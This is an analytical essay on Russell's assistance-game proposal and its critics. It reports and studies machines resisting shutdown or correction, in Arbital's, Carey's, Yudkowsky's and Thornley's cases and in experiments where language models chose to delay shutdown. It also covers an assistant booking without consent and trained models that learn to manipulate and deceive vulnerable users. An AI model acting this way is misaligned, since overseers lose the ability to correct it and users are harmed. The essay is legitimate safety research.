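The Arbital article describes a machine that considers three objectives equally likely to be what people want. It starts work on one of them, and its programmers walk towards the off switch. The machine concludes that this objective was wrong and gives the other two a 50% chance each. It can now carry on regardless, switch to either remaining objective, aim for a compromise between them, or shut down and let people pursue the right one themselves.

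Shutting down may well be the best of these options. Suppose the machine would score 100 points by pursuing the right objective and 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and that a guess would average 50, as would the best compromise. If the machine shut down, people would score 60, because they are less capable but know which objective is right. In reality, people might want any of a vast number of things, so guesses and compromises would be worth much less than 50.

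But the machine also has a sixth option: avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which objective is right, and then pursue that objective. If the study lowers the score by 5 points, this option is worth 95. The programmers' knowledge still gives the machine a reason to watch them closely, but no longer a reason to let them take over.

Designers might try to remove this option by making the machine believe it can never find out which objective is right. The machine would then also have to believe that people's behaviour has nothing to do with the right objective, so it would have no reason to defer to them. It would average the objectives it still considers possible and treat the result as a fixed objective.

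The machine would also resist repairs to its learning rule. If programmers corrected a mistake in the rule, the new version would lead to a different objective, which the machine would judge by its current rule. According to the article, correction would be unnecessary only if the rule reliably led to what people really want. Designers could then let the machine improve itself as fast as it could.

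### Confident and wrong

A machine can stop deferring while it is still quite uncertain about what a person wants, as long as it is sure what she ought to decide. Rob, the digital assistant, gained 8 by asking Alice about a hotel worth between −40 and 60 to her, and 0.5 when the range was −10 to 90. Suppose Rob has since narrowed the range to between 5 and 75. Booking is worth 40 on average, and so is asking, because Alice should approve whatever the exact value is. If there is a 1% chance that she will wrongly refuse, asking is worth only 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, so Rob books without asking.

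If Rob is right, Alice gets a hotel she likes. The case where Rob is wrong matters most. Perhaps its model includes price, comfort and location, but not who owns the hotel. This hotel belongs to Alice's former husband, and a stay there would be worth −60 to her. Rob still calculates a value of 40 for booking and 39.6 for asking her. Because of this mistaken 0.4 advantage, it books without asking, and Alice has no chance to avoid the loss of 60.

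Protesting won't help her. Every value that Rob considers possible, from 5 to 75, gives the same 1% chance of a refusal, so a refusal doesn't change how likely Rob thinks each value is, and the average stays at 40. Three independent refusals should be a one-in-a-million event, but Rob learns nothing from those either, because it can only compare the possibilities in its prior with one another. A person in Rob's place would start to suspect that the model was missing something.

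### A plus sign for a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes how an ordinary programming error could have the same effect. In its scenario, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ represents something about her preferences that only she knows. The value of θ is equally likely to be 0, which makes the risky action worth 2, or 1, which makes it worth −50. She recommends an action, and the machine decides whether to follow her advice.

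In 90% of cases, the machine has the correct formula for the value of the risky action, 2 − 52θ. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine calculates the value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and takes the risky action whatever she recommends. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of all cases. She loses 50 in each of these, which reduces her expected result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in each of the other cases, which adds no more than 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so on average she would be better off without the machine.

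Carey then lets her tell the machine to shut down after it has started on the risky path. The machine treats this as advice too. It assumes that she recommends the best action except for random slips, which happen less than 1% of the time. By its faulty formula, carrying on is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. Since shutting down is therefore never the best action, the machine has to treat her order as a slip, and it ignores her even though it is still uncertain about θ and still trying to serve her.

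A shutdown command that took effect automatically would solve this. She could always recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it chose the risky one. This gives her 1 when the formula is correct and 0 when it isn't, an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine that knows about the command has a reason to find a route on which nobody can use it.

Carey tried two repairs. The first was a large reward for shutting down, but a machine with the correct formula would also shut down to get it, and so do nothing useful. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by making the value of shutting down depend on whether the person has asked for it. Carey's second repair gave the machine, on shutting down, a reward equal to what it would have expected from carrying on. This works if bypassing the switch would reduce the machine's reward. But if the machine could gain even slightly by bypassing the switch,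 for example by putting its hardware to another use, it would do so.

He also criticised a proposed safeguard in which the machine follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. The check can miss a fault in how the model classifies actions. If the model does not distinguish a good action from a bad one, it may predict every order perfectly, and the machine may then always carry out the bad action.

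Carey chose his numbers to illustrate the problem, so they don't indicate how common such faults would be. But they show that a single error in the prior, the reward formula or the list of actions can make the theorem's guarantee fail. He would rather rely on a small shutdown module that engineers could check rigorously. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the framework of assistance games, so he objects to relying on uncertainty alone.

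### Russell and Yudkowsky on shutdown

Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2022, in replies that Scott Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. Alexander had illustrated the problem with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its makers ask it to let them switch it off, because only they know which colour that is. It asks them, they answer red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

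Russell thought the example was based on a misunderstanding of his proposal. His machine would start with a weak prior and gradually converge on what people want. It could be certain that people wanted a universe of paperclips only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility. Such a machine effectively has a fixed, known objective, and Russell had always said that it would resist correction.

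Russell also answered the sixth option, staying on to observe people. He argued that observing is itself an action, so the machine should propose it and wait for their decision, unless it already knows what they will decide. He saw no problem with observing if it is guaranteed to be harmless, but a machine that might be using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks has a reason to ask. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that the machine can foresee this and defend itself in the meantime.

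Russell's answer is a good one for a machine with a sound model, because a programmer rushing to switch it off is strong evidence that continuing is not harmless. It doesn't help with Carey's faulty machine, which has already attributed the programmer's behaviour to a mistake.

Russell then argued that a small error would do little harm. Suppose the prior rules out people's true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, in the sense that a machine maximising it would still give people 99.9% of what they could have had. They would probably be far better off than if they had relied on their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that the error would be large. He expects that once the machine has stopped looking for evidence, any learning rule that anyone knows how to state will have ended up so far from human values that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about.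 If somebody did find a perfect rule, the machine would in his view be safe but would still not accept correction, so if they left out a line of its code, it would not let them put the line back.

Russell's conclusion follows from how he defines the error, so the disagreement is about whether errors in learning will fit that definition. If a machine scores every possible future on a 100-point scale and is never wrong by more than 0.1 points, the future it chooses can be at most 0.2 points worse than the best one. But a machine could also account correctly for 999 of the thousand things people need and leave out breathable air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content service failed through this kind of omission. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered evidence about how close a learned objective would come. Alexander declined to judge between them and thought the key question was whether a machine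 could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody could correct.

### Is the real problem the prior?

Defenders of uncertainty can reply that Arbital's example combines two problems, and that the problem of fully updated deference is mostly the problem of a bad prior. If the prior includes what people truly want, the machine will resist shutdown only when it believes people would be worse off without it. People should leave it on if that belief is true. Otherwise the problem is a mistaken belief, perhaps due to a bug, and bugs threaten almost every approach to AI safety. A more serious worry, on this view, is that developers may have commercial reasons to favour machines that get things done over machines that judge their own uncertainty well.

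This is a fair diagnosis, but setting aside the bad prior ignores the main reason for wanting a machine that accepts correction, which was the hope that people wouldn't have to get the learning rule right the first time. If the machine accepts correction only when the rule is right, they have no protection against a wrong one.

There are still some grounds for optimism. Machines may not run out of things to learn for a long time. A capable machine is also unlikely to be very uncertain about whether people want to be killed. Research on human psychology might keep pace with AI, so that the best available prior is always good enough for the machines of the time. Designers with a good prior could also let a less powerful program do the learning first and inspect its conclusions, which should reveal something as blatant as a wish for paperclips. These are reasonable hopes for the next few generations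 of machines, but a powerful machine that has settled on a wrong answer would still have no reason to defer.

### Putting obedience first

Other researchers have tried to make machines correctable without relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes giving a machine five scores. In order of importance, they reward waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. The machine maximises a weighted total of these scores, with the weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience.

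For example, let the task score run from −1 to 1 and the weights be 40, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting for permission adds 40 to the total and acting without it subtracts 40, a difference of 80. Telling the truth instead of lying adds 44, side effects can subtract up to 21, and the task can change the total by at most 2. Even if acting without permission improved all three as much as possible, the machine would gain only 67 and lose 80, so it waits however sure it is that its plan is good.

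This avoids two weaknesses of LeCun's proposed penalty. Because the task score has a limit, no amount of money or coffee can outweigh the safety scores. The second score depends on whether the switch would work if somebody used it, not on how likely they are to use it, so bringing good coffee incurs no penalty. Whether the score would also cover a locked kitchen door depends on how well the designers defined a working switch.

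Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the machine always waits for the person if it can, even when the person makes mistakes. The machine therefore asks about everything, which defeats much of the purpose of making it autonomous. Obedience doesn't guarantee good results either. Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average assumes that switching the machine off does no harm on average, and that the overseer stops every action with a worse expected result than switching it off. An overseer who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may miss some of these.

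The machine must also learn the five scores accurately. For a single decision, Nayebi proves an upper limit on the chance of a violation, which rises in proportion to the errors in the scores and in the machine's planning. A sign error in the first score would be as bad as the one in Carey's scenario, but engineers would probably find it sooner because they can easily see whether a machine waited for permission.

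His guarantee for longer tasks holds only if every safety margin is larger than anything the machine could gain or lose in all later rounds combined. The margin that protects against side effects is always smaller than the fourth weight, while each later round can change the total by more than nine times that weight. The condition can therefore be met only if the machine cares less than a tenth as much about each round as about the one before. This means the theorem doesn't cover an agent that plans far ahead, which is the kind most likely to see an advantage in avoiding shutdown.

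### Machines that don't mind when they stop

Thornley's proposal lets a machine have almost any goals, but takes away its preferences about how long it runs. The theorem that Thorstad criticised, from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), assumes that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Thornley (2025) drops this assumption in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. His agent prefers one run to another only if they are the same length, and if it could simply pick between a short run and a long one, it would choose at random.

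He tests the idea on an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. The effort of resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip but makes an early shutdown much less likely.

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping early | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows shutdown | 1 | 3 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Resists shutdown | 0 | 2 | 10% | 1.8 |

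An ordinary maximiser resists because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length, and allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at either length. Resisting would mean giving up that paperclip for a better chance of a long run, which the agent doesn't value. Similarly, if a shop gives you a free ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour, you won't bribe the owner to bias the wheel if you have no preference among the flavours.

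The agent allows shutdown even though its goal is terrible, so the proposal doesn't depend on a correct prior. It should still allow shutdown once it has learned all it can about people, because nothing it learns would make it value running longer for its own sake. The argument does assume that resisting always means giving up something the agent cares about. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because the agent can't use the same time and energy for anything else. An agent might still block its off switch by accident, for instance by building a paperclip factory on top of it, so he recommends having several switches. He also admits that an agent might build other agents that resist. Exact copies would share its lack of preference, and he expects it to be hard for an agent to make capable agents that don't.

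Thorstad objects that these agents sacrifice performance. He considers an agent that collects coins on a grid and can press a button to delay its shutdown. If it can collect one coin in the normal time and two by delaying, an ordinary agent delays and gets two, while one that chooses at random whether to delay averages 1.5. If delaying yielded 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. Thorstad compares the reasoning to that of a tax dodger who decides that he will be richer if he doesn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

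Thornley discusses a similar case, in which someone refuses to pay for protection and comes back to a smashed windscreen. That person made a mistake because he would rather have paid and kept the windscreen. Thornley's agent has no such preference for a longer run, so it loses nothing by its own standards. But its owner may lose a lot, and Thorstad's objection is about the agent's usefulness to its owner.

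Outside simple grids, Thornley expects capable agents to stop choosing at random, because every action will leave some chance of each possible length of time before shutdown. He proves that, under further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It can therefore still invest. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or $3 later if it is still running. It gives early and late shutdown equal weight, so it scores investing at 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar now at 1 + 1 = 2, and it invests. That is sensible if it will probably keep running, but it would also invest if it had a 99% chance of being shut down before the investment paid off, when investing would earn an average of three cents instead of $1.

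Experiments have so far produced modest results. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards shutdownable agents*, trained four fairly small language models with a reward that shrinks whenever a model keeps choosing the same run length. They then described tasks in which a model could delay its shutdown by accepting a worse result at each run length. In one, the model was summarising a legal case and could write a script that would probably keep it running longer. The script would lower the quality of the summary at either length but raise the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. After training with an ordinary reward, Qwen3-14B chose such delays in 87% of its answers, and the new method cut this to 68%. For Gemma 4 12B, the new method cut the rate only from 98% to 93%. When delaying brought a smaller gain, it cut Qwen3-14B's rate from 71% to 45%.

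The trained models still almost always picked the better piece of work for whichever length they chose. But Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from everyday usefulness, which they have not yet tested. The models were also answering questions about imaginary shutdowns. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a tool that Thornley helped develop, could provide a more realistic test. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work and lets the agent check whether the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop.

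Cullen and colleagues also accept that training a machine to have no preference about when it stops might be as hard as training it to want the right things, which would make the method useless as a failsafe. Thornley expects it to be easier, partly because developers can always observe how long a run lasted and so can reward the machine accurately. They have no such direct measure of what people want.

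## Can human behaviour tell a machine what people want?

Russell's third principle requires a machine to learn people's preferences from their behaviour. But people often act against their own preferences, and those preferences change, sometimes because of the machine. Some critics also doubt that anyone has a single utility function for a machine to learn.

### One bad move, several explanations

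Russell illustrates the first difficulty with a game of chess in which one player makes a move that guarantees her defeat. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose. The Go champion Lee Sedol made at least one such move in his match against AlphaGo, but he obviously wanted to win.

The machine has to infer both what the player wants and how she turns that into moves. Several combinations of the two predict the same losing move.

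| What she wants | How she chooses her move |
|---|---|
| To win | Looks two moves ahead and misses the trap |
| To lose | Plays perfectly |
| To win | Always picks the move that serves her goal worst |
| Nothing in particular | Makes this move whatever she wants |

Watching her for longer doesn't settle the question. If she takes lessons and celebrates her wins, the machine can treat these as further mistakes by someone who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem remains even if the machine can already predict everything a person would do in every situation. They call the process that turns a person's goals into actions a planner, and prove that any reward function fits the person's behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner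 produces the person's actual behaviour whatever the reward is.

Without further assumptions, the machine can't even limit the damage. If the worst possible policy would leave a person 100 points short of the best result, then whatever the machine does, it can't rule out a reward function under which that person ends up at least 50 points short.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a machine can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest theory that fits the person's behaviour, as scientists usually do when many theories fit the same data. They measure the complexity of a goal and planner by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. A learner that favours simplicity typically halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit, so a theory whose description is 10 bits longer starts out about 1,000 times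 less probable. If two theories both predict the person's behaviour perfectly, observation never changes their relative odds.

The argument has three steps. First, a computer can work out the player's behaviour from any correct account of her goal and planner, using only a short extra program. Second, another short program can turn a description of her behaviour into an absurd account of it, such as one in which she is rewarded for whatever she does and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This absurd account is therefore almost as short as the simplest correct one. Third, a sensible account has to contain a lot of information that the absurd one leaves out. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would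 have to specify how much each such bias distorts each decision.

A machine that accepted the absurd account would treat nothing she did as a mistake, and might help her lose at chess. Choosing the simplest account also can't distinguish someone who competently tries to win from someone who wants to lose and always does what serves that goal worst. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, but a machine that chose the wrong version would work against everything she wanted.

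The third step is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language that describes the sensible account in a single digit. Even so, the argument is enough to show that a machine can't rely on more data and a preference for simple explanations to work out what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which the machine can't learn from observation alone.

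They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Human writing contains a vast number of such judgments, and a language model trained on it will readily produce the explanation that a chess player who blundered was trying to win. Such models may be the most practical source of the missing assumptions, although using them means assuming that what people write about motives can be trusted. People's judgments also vary. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people have changed their minds about which answer to a puzzle was rational after hearing an argument.

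### Models of human error

Russell's proposal allows a machine to start with assumptions about people. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that it must understand something about the mental processes behind a person's behaviour. For example, someone writing a sentence considers how to finish it, not whether to burn down the house for the insurance instead. If an exhausted mother slaps her ten-year-old, a machine should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not sadism. Her anger can also be evidence of what she wants, as she may be upset about unfinished homework because she wants the child to do well.

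A cruder model treats people as usually choosing what they prefer and making random mistakes. It can give badly wrong results when the mistakes are systematic. Suppose Harriet wants to eat fruit after dinner but gives in to cake every night. A machine that assumes she picks what she prefers 80% of the time, and starts with even odds, multiplies the odds in favour of cake by 0.8/0.2 = 4 each night. After ten nights it puts the odds that she prefers cake at about a million to one, even though she prefers fruit.

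A better model would allow for temptation. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, then choose the earlier one when it becomes available. A machine could therefore compare what Harriet puts on her shopping list with what she eats. But it would still need to assume that the list is the better guide to what she wants.

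Other models focus on limited thinking time. MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* describes a method that infers an agent's "inference budget", a limit on how much it can compute, from a few of its past actions. A chess player who avoids traps two moves deep but falls into those five moves deep probably wants to win but can't see that far ahead. Someone who wanted to lose would fall into the shallow traps too. Edge's *Humans* similarly argues that a superintelligent machine should not conclude from our failure to cure cancer that we don't want a cure.

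These methods address the practical problem much better than the theoretical one. They work because they assume that a person is trying to get what she wants within her limits, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. That assumption is very reasonable for chess, but it is less clear what to assume when someone stays in an unhappy marriage or keeps putting off a visit to the doctor.

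*Human Compatible* also notes that machines can't infer what people want the way other people can. A child can work out what her mother wants by imagining what she herself would want if she behaved like that, because their minds work in much the same way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to influence people's feedback instead, by training them to judge a machine's behaviour in the way its learning algorithm assumes they do, or by changing the question they answer. This may make deliberate feedback easier to interpret, but it can't help with behaviour that people never meant as feedback.

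### Which version of a person should the machine help?

All these models can treat a person's preferences as fixed and explain only her mistakes. The standard assistance game also treats preferences as fixed. Russell distinguishes two ways real people depart from this assumption. In what he calls a preference update, a person learns something about preferences she already had. Russell would do this if he tried durian, a fruit he has deliberately avoided, which some people find sublime and others compare to sewage. A preference change isn't a response to evidence about what one wants, and could be caused by brain surgery or years of propaganda.

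Updates cause little trouble, since an assistance game can include a person who is still learning what she likes. When her preferences themselves change, the machine has to decide whether to serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035. Ulysses told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and to ignore any later order to release him. But people often change their minds about medical treatment after they become seriously ill, and it is much less obvious that doctors should follow the wishes these patients expressed when they were well.

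Russell says that his principles allow for change because the machine serves the current preferences of living people. That would stop it from imposing the values of its long-dead designers, but it could still influence how people's preferences change. Russell himself warns that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The standard game rules this out only by assuming that a person's preferences are settled before the machine acts.

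### Bob and the conspiracy videos

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, analyses what happens when a machine can change what someone wants. It extends the Markov decision process by letting the person's reward function change from step to step, partly in response to the machine's actions. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates each showing at −100 before his conversion and +100 after it. If the system stops showing them, he goes back to his old self.

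Suppose there are three steps and doing nothing is worth 0. The best policy then depends on which Bob does the rating.

| Whose ratings count | Always show conspiracy theories | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Recommendation systems that learn from clicks come closest to the first row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training chatbots to the last row, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

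In the middle row, which looks safest, the system protects whatever preferences Bob happened to start with. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned what he wanted, it would keep him one, and if he somehow recovered, it would convert him again. Asking him regularly what he wants might not help, since he would keep saying he wanted more conspiracy theories. Serving someone's original wishes can even make him reject them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it while he was miserable.

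Designers might try to remove the incentive by making the system plan less far ahead. Over two steps, converting Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0, which is no better than leaving him alone. But some kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. Clickbait attracts clicks now but erodes users' trust in the service later, and only a system that looks ahead would count that loss. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

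Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the machine should optimise and found that each either encourages influence people may not want or makes the machine too cautious to be useful. The most careful definition allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no AI system at all. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. The arithmetic also can't distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate. The numbers could be exactly the same if the system were encouraging Bob to practise the piano, which he hated at first and later loved, and many people would approve of that.

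This is a harder problem for Russell than the ambiguity of a chess move. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows how every version of Bob would rate every action, and how each action would change him. Even with nothing left to learn about his preferences, somebody still has to decide which version of Bob counts, so the machine can't solve the problem by being uncertain and asking questions.

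### Evidence and proposed answers

Experiments suggest that the incentive to exploit people is real. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who were vulnerable to it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. At that rate, a tester who checked 50 random users would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable ones. The study used simulated users and measured tactics for winning approval, not lasting changes in what anyone wanted. Still, a model that can identify people it can manipulate already has part of the ability it would need to change what they want.

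Asking permission is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *The Specification Trap* describes an assistant that must obtain its users' consent and becomes deeply involved in their lives. Its training favoured behaviour that made users trusting, because trusting users are easier to assist. They come to trust it and agree to things they would once have refused, although the assistant never breaks its rule about consent.

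A useful machine cannot avoid influencing what people want, because it changes their experiences and, as Russell points out, experiences shape preferences. He suggests that machines could learn which *processes* of change people accept. Someone might welcome whatever new preferences came from travelling, debating or thinking hard about life, without knowing them in advance. He admits that some people would deny that such processes are neutral, and recommends "extreme caution" about deliberately engineering preferences on a large scale.

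Kanwal and Tran take up the idea of governing the process in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). They criticise personalised assistants for treating currently inferred preferences as a fixed target. They want developers to regulate how AI systems shape people's preferences over time, so that the changes involve no manipulation and people endorse them on reflection. The aim is sensible, but the converted Bob might also endorse his new views on reflection, so developers would still have to say what makes a change legitimate.

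A more radical response is to stop trying to learn what people want. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that machines aim to increase people's power to pursue a wide range of possible goals, because their actual goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty. Russell expects a machine in an assistance game to begin similarly, by giving a person more options when it has no information yet about her preferences.

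### Is there a utility function to find?

*The Specification Trap* denies the assumption made so far that each version of a person has definite preferences. It follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it must rank any two outcomes as better, worse or equal. If Berlin is right, some outcomes cannot be compared in this way, and no utility function can represent everything a person values. Assistance games assume that a person has a utility function, which would then be a mistaken claim about ethics presented as a modelling choice.

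For example, suppose Alice can't choose between becoming a librarian and becoming a coal miner. If the two careers had equal utility for her, an extra $10 a year for librarians should make her choose that career. If she still can't choose, no pair of utilities can represent her preferences.

Russell uses the same two careers to explain hesitation differently. Alice may not know how she would feel about coal dust, how well she would do in either job, or whether the local mine will stay open. He thinks that people often have a clear preference between two complete future lives even when they can't choose between two brief descriptions. Berlin claims that some conflicts would remain even then. A machine that only watches Alice hesitate can't tell which explanation is right, so it can't tell whether finding out more would help her choose.

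Psychology offers further evidence against a single utility function, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Daniel Kahneman had people hold a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and, in another trial, do the same and then keep it in for 30 more seconds at 15°C. Most preferred to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. Kahneman concluded that people have an experiencing self and a remembering self with different preferences. Russell replies that people need not judge an experience by adding up the pleasure of each moment. Someone may prefer five moments worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five worth 10 each, even though the total is lower, perhaps because she will remember the best one for years.

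Framing effects are harder to explain this way. People think better of a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the figures are equivalent. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran take such findings to show that people often construct a preference when asked for one. A defender of Russell can call some of these answers mistakes, but must then say which wording reveals what the person really wants.

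The usual technical response to Berlin is to keep several scores separate, as Benavoli and colleagues do. *The Specification Trap* objects that this only postpones the problem. A moderation system that weighs free expression against users' safety must eventually leave a post up or take it down. It can apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and it can't ask about every post. This is true, but human moderators face the same choice and often make defensible decisions without a common measure. The objection is serious for a machine that treats its ranking as complete and correct, but much weaker for one that only tries to be helpful.

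### How good an estimate is enough?

A machine may not need to know a person's true utility function, or need her to have one, to avoid serious harm and do some good. A gardener can help a tree by watering it and clearing parasites from its bark without knowing whether the tree has goals. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, in ways that both consider acceptable, although philosophers have no agreed theory of how to do it.

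This reply works well for tasks on which plausible accounts of what a person wants agree. Whether Harriet really prefers cake or fruit, she doesn't want her kitchen to burn down. The reply works less well when a machine optimises hard, because an estimate that ranks ordinary options correctly can be badly wrong about extreme ones that nobody has chosen or refused. The reply also assumes that the person stays roughly the same while the machine helps her. An estimate of her tastes may be good enough for booking a hotel, but an AI companion that talks to her every day for ten years could influence those tastes.

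## Should machines aim to satisfy human preferences at all?

Under Russell's first principle, a machine should try to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. Several critics think this would be the wrong aim even if the machine could read everyone's preferences without error and those preferences never changed. Most accept his diagnosis that fixed objectives are dangerous and dispute only his remedy, though one of the arguments below affects both.

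### Why preferences and not values

By "preferences", Russell means how a person would rank whole future lives if they could watch a film of each. Preferences therefore cover everything the person cares about, including what happens to other people and to animals. He avoids the word "values" because it has two meanings. In economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, so even a pizza has value. In ordinary speech, values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas, so people who hear that machines need human values ask whose values the engineers will install.

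Russell wants the machine to predict what each person would choose, using eight billion separate models if necessary, without adopting anyone's preferences as its own. A robot in a vegetarian household would not cook meat there, but could cook it for the neighbours if its owner lent it to them. Observing bad behaviour would not make a machine bad, just as studying crime does not turn criminologists into criminals. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education, the machine should learn that he wants them educated and look for a way to help that harms nobody.

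Russell isn't much worried about moral dilemmas either. He thinks a machine could get most of them wrong without causing a catastrophe, because a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, and he doesn't consider the survival of humanity a dilemma. This is a fair answer to the objection that engineers must settle moral philosophy before they can build a safe machine. But his first principle requires more than avoiding catastrophe, and its other requirements raise harder questions.

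### Malicious preferences

Some people want others to suffer. In Russell's simple model of this, Alice's utility is her own well-being plus Bob's well-being multiplied by a number that measures how much she cares about him. Bob's utility has the same form. A robot that maximises the sum of their utilities counts each person's well-being once for that person, and again in proportion to how much the other cares about them.

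| How much Alice cares about Bob | How much Bob cares about Alice | Weight on Alice's well-being | Weight on Bob's well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, Alice hates Bob so much that Robbie raises the total by hurting him.

Russell's reply comes from the economist John Harsanyi, whose version of utilitarianism resembles the first principle. Harsanyi argued that goodwill towards one person can never oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else, so he left preferences for hurting others out of the sum. In slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell similarly proposes to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. If Robbie treats Alice's −2 as 0, Bob's well-being counts fully again.

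Envy has the same mathematical effect as sadism but is much more common, so it is harder for a machine to ignore. The development economist Jeffrey Sachs told Russell about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was quite happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Russell admits that it may be hard for a machine to distinguish someone who cares a lot about others but is envious from someone who cares only a little. He also thinks some pride may be essential to self-esteem, so ignoring it could do harm.

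Ignoring malice is sensible, but it is a moral judgment that designers make in advance, and it overrides what some people want. Designers must make another moral judgment in the case in the table's second row, where Bob is kind and Alice is selfish, so the robot favours Alice. Russell grants that this may seem grossly unfair, though Bob would not object, and it looks less strange if Alice is his newborn daughter. Whichever way designers decide, they put some of their own values into the machine.

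### Wanting the wrong things

People also want things because they are misinformed. Russell's definition avoids much of this problem because it is based on which future life a person would prefer after watching a full film of each, when they would know how each one turns out. The definition also rules out some clumsy ways of helping. If Harriet wants to climb Everest, Robbie the robot shouldn't carry her to the top, because the life she prefers includes the climb.

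Li (2021), in *Free Will and Machines*, gives the harder example of a drug addict who wishes he didn't want the drug. Li argues that a machine learning from his behaviour might supply the drug more and more efficiently. But if the addict would choose the film of his future in which he recovers, the machine has inferred his preferences wrongly, as it could from Harriet's nightly cake. That is a flaw in how the machine learns preferences, not a reason for it to aim at something other than satisfying them.

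Deprivation causes a deeper problem, because it can change the ranking itself. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. Suppose a woman grew up where girls never went to school. She might watch a film of herself as an engineer and still feel that such a life was not for her. The film would give her information, but she would judge it by preferences that her circumstances gave her. Russell's best answer is that machines could learn which kinds of preference change people find acceptable, such as those that come from travel and debate. Robbie could then offer her a visit to a college, but she might not want to go.

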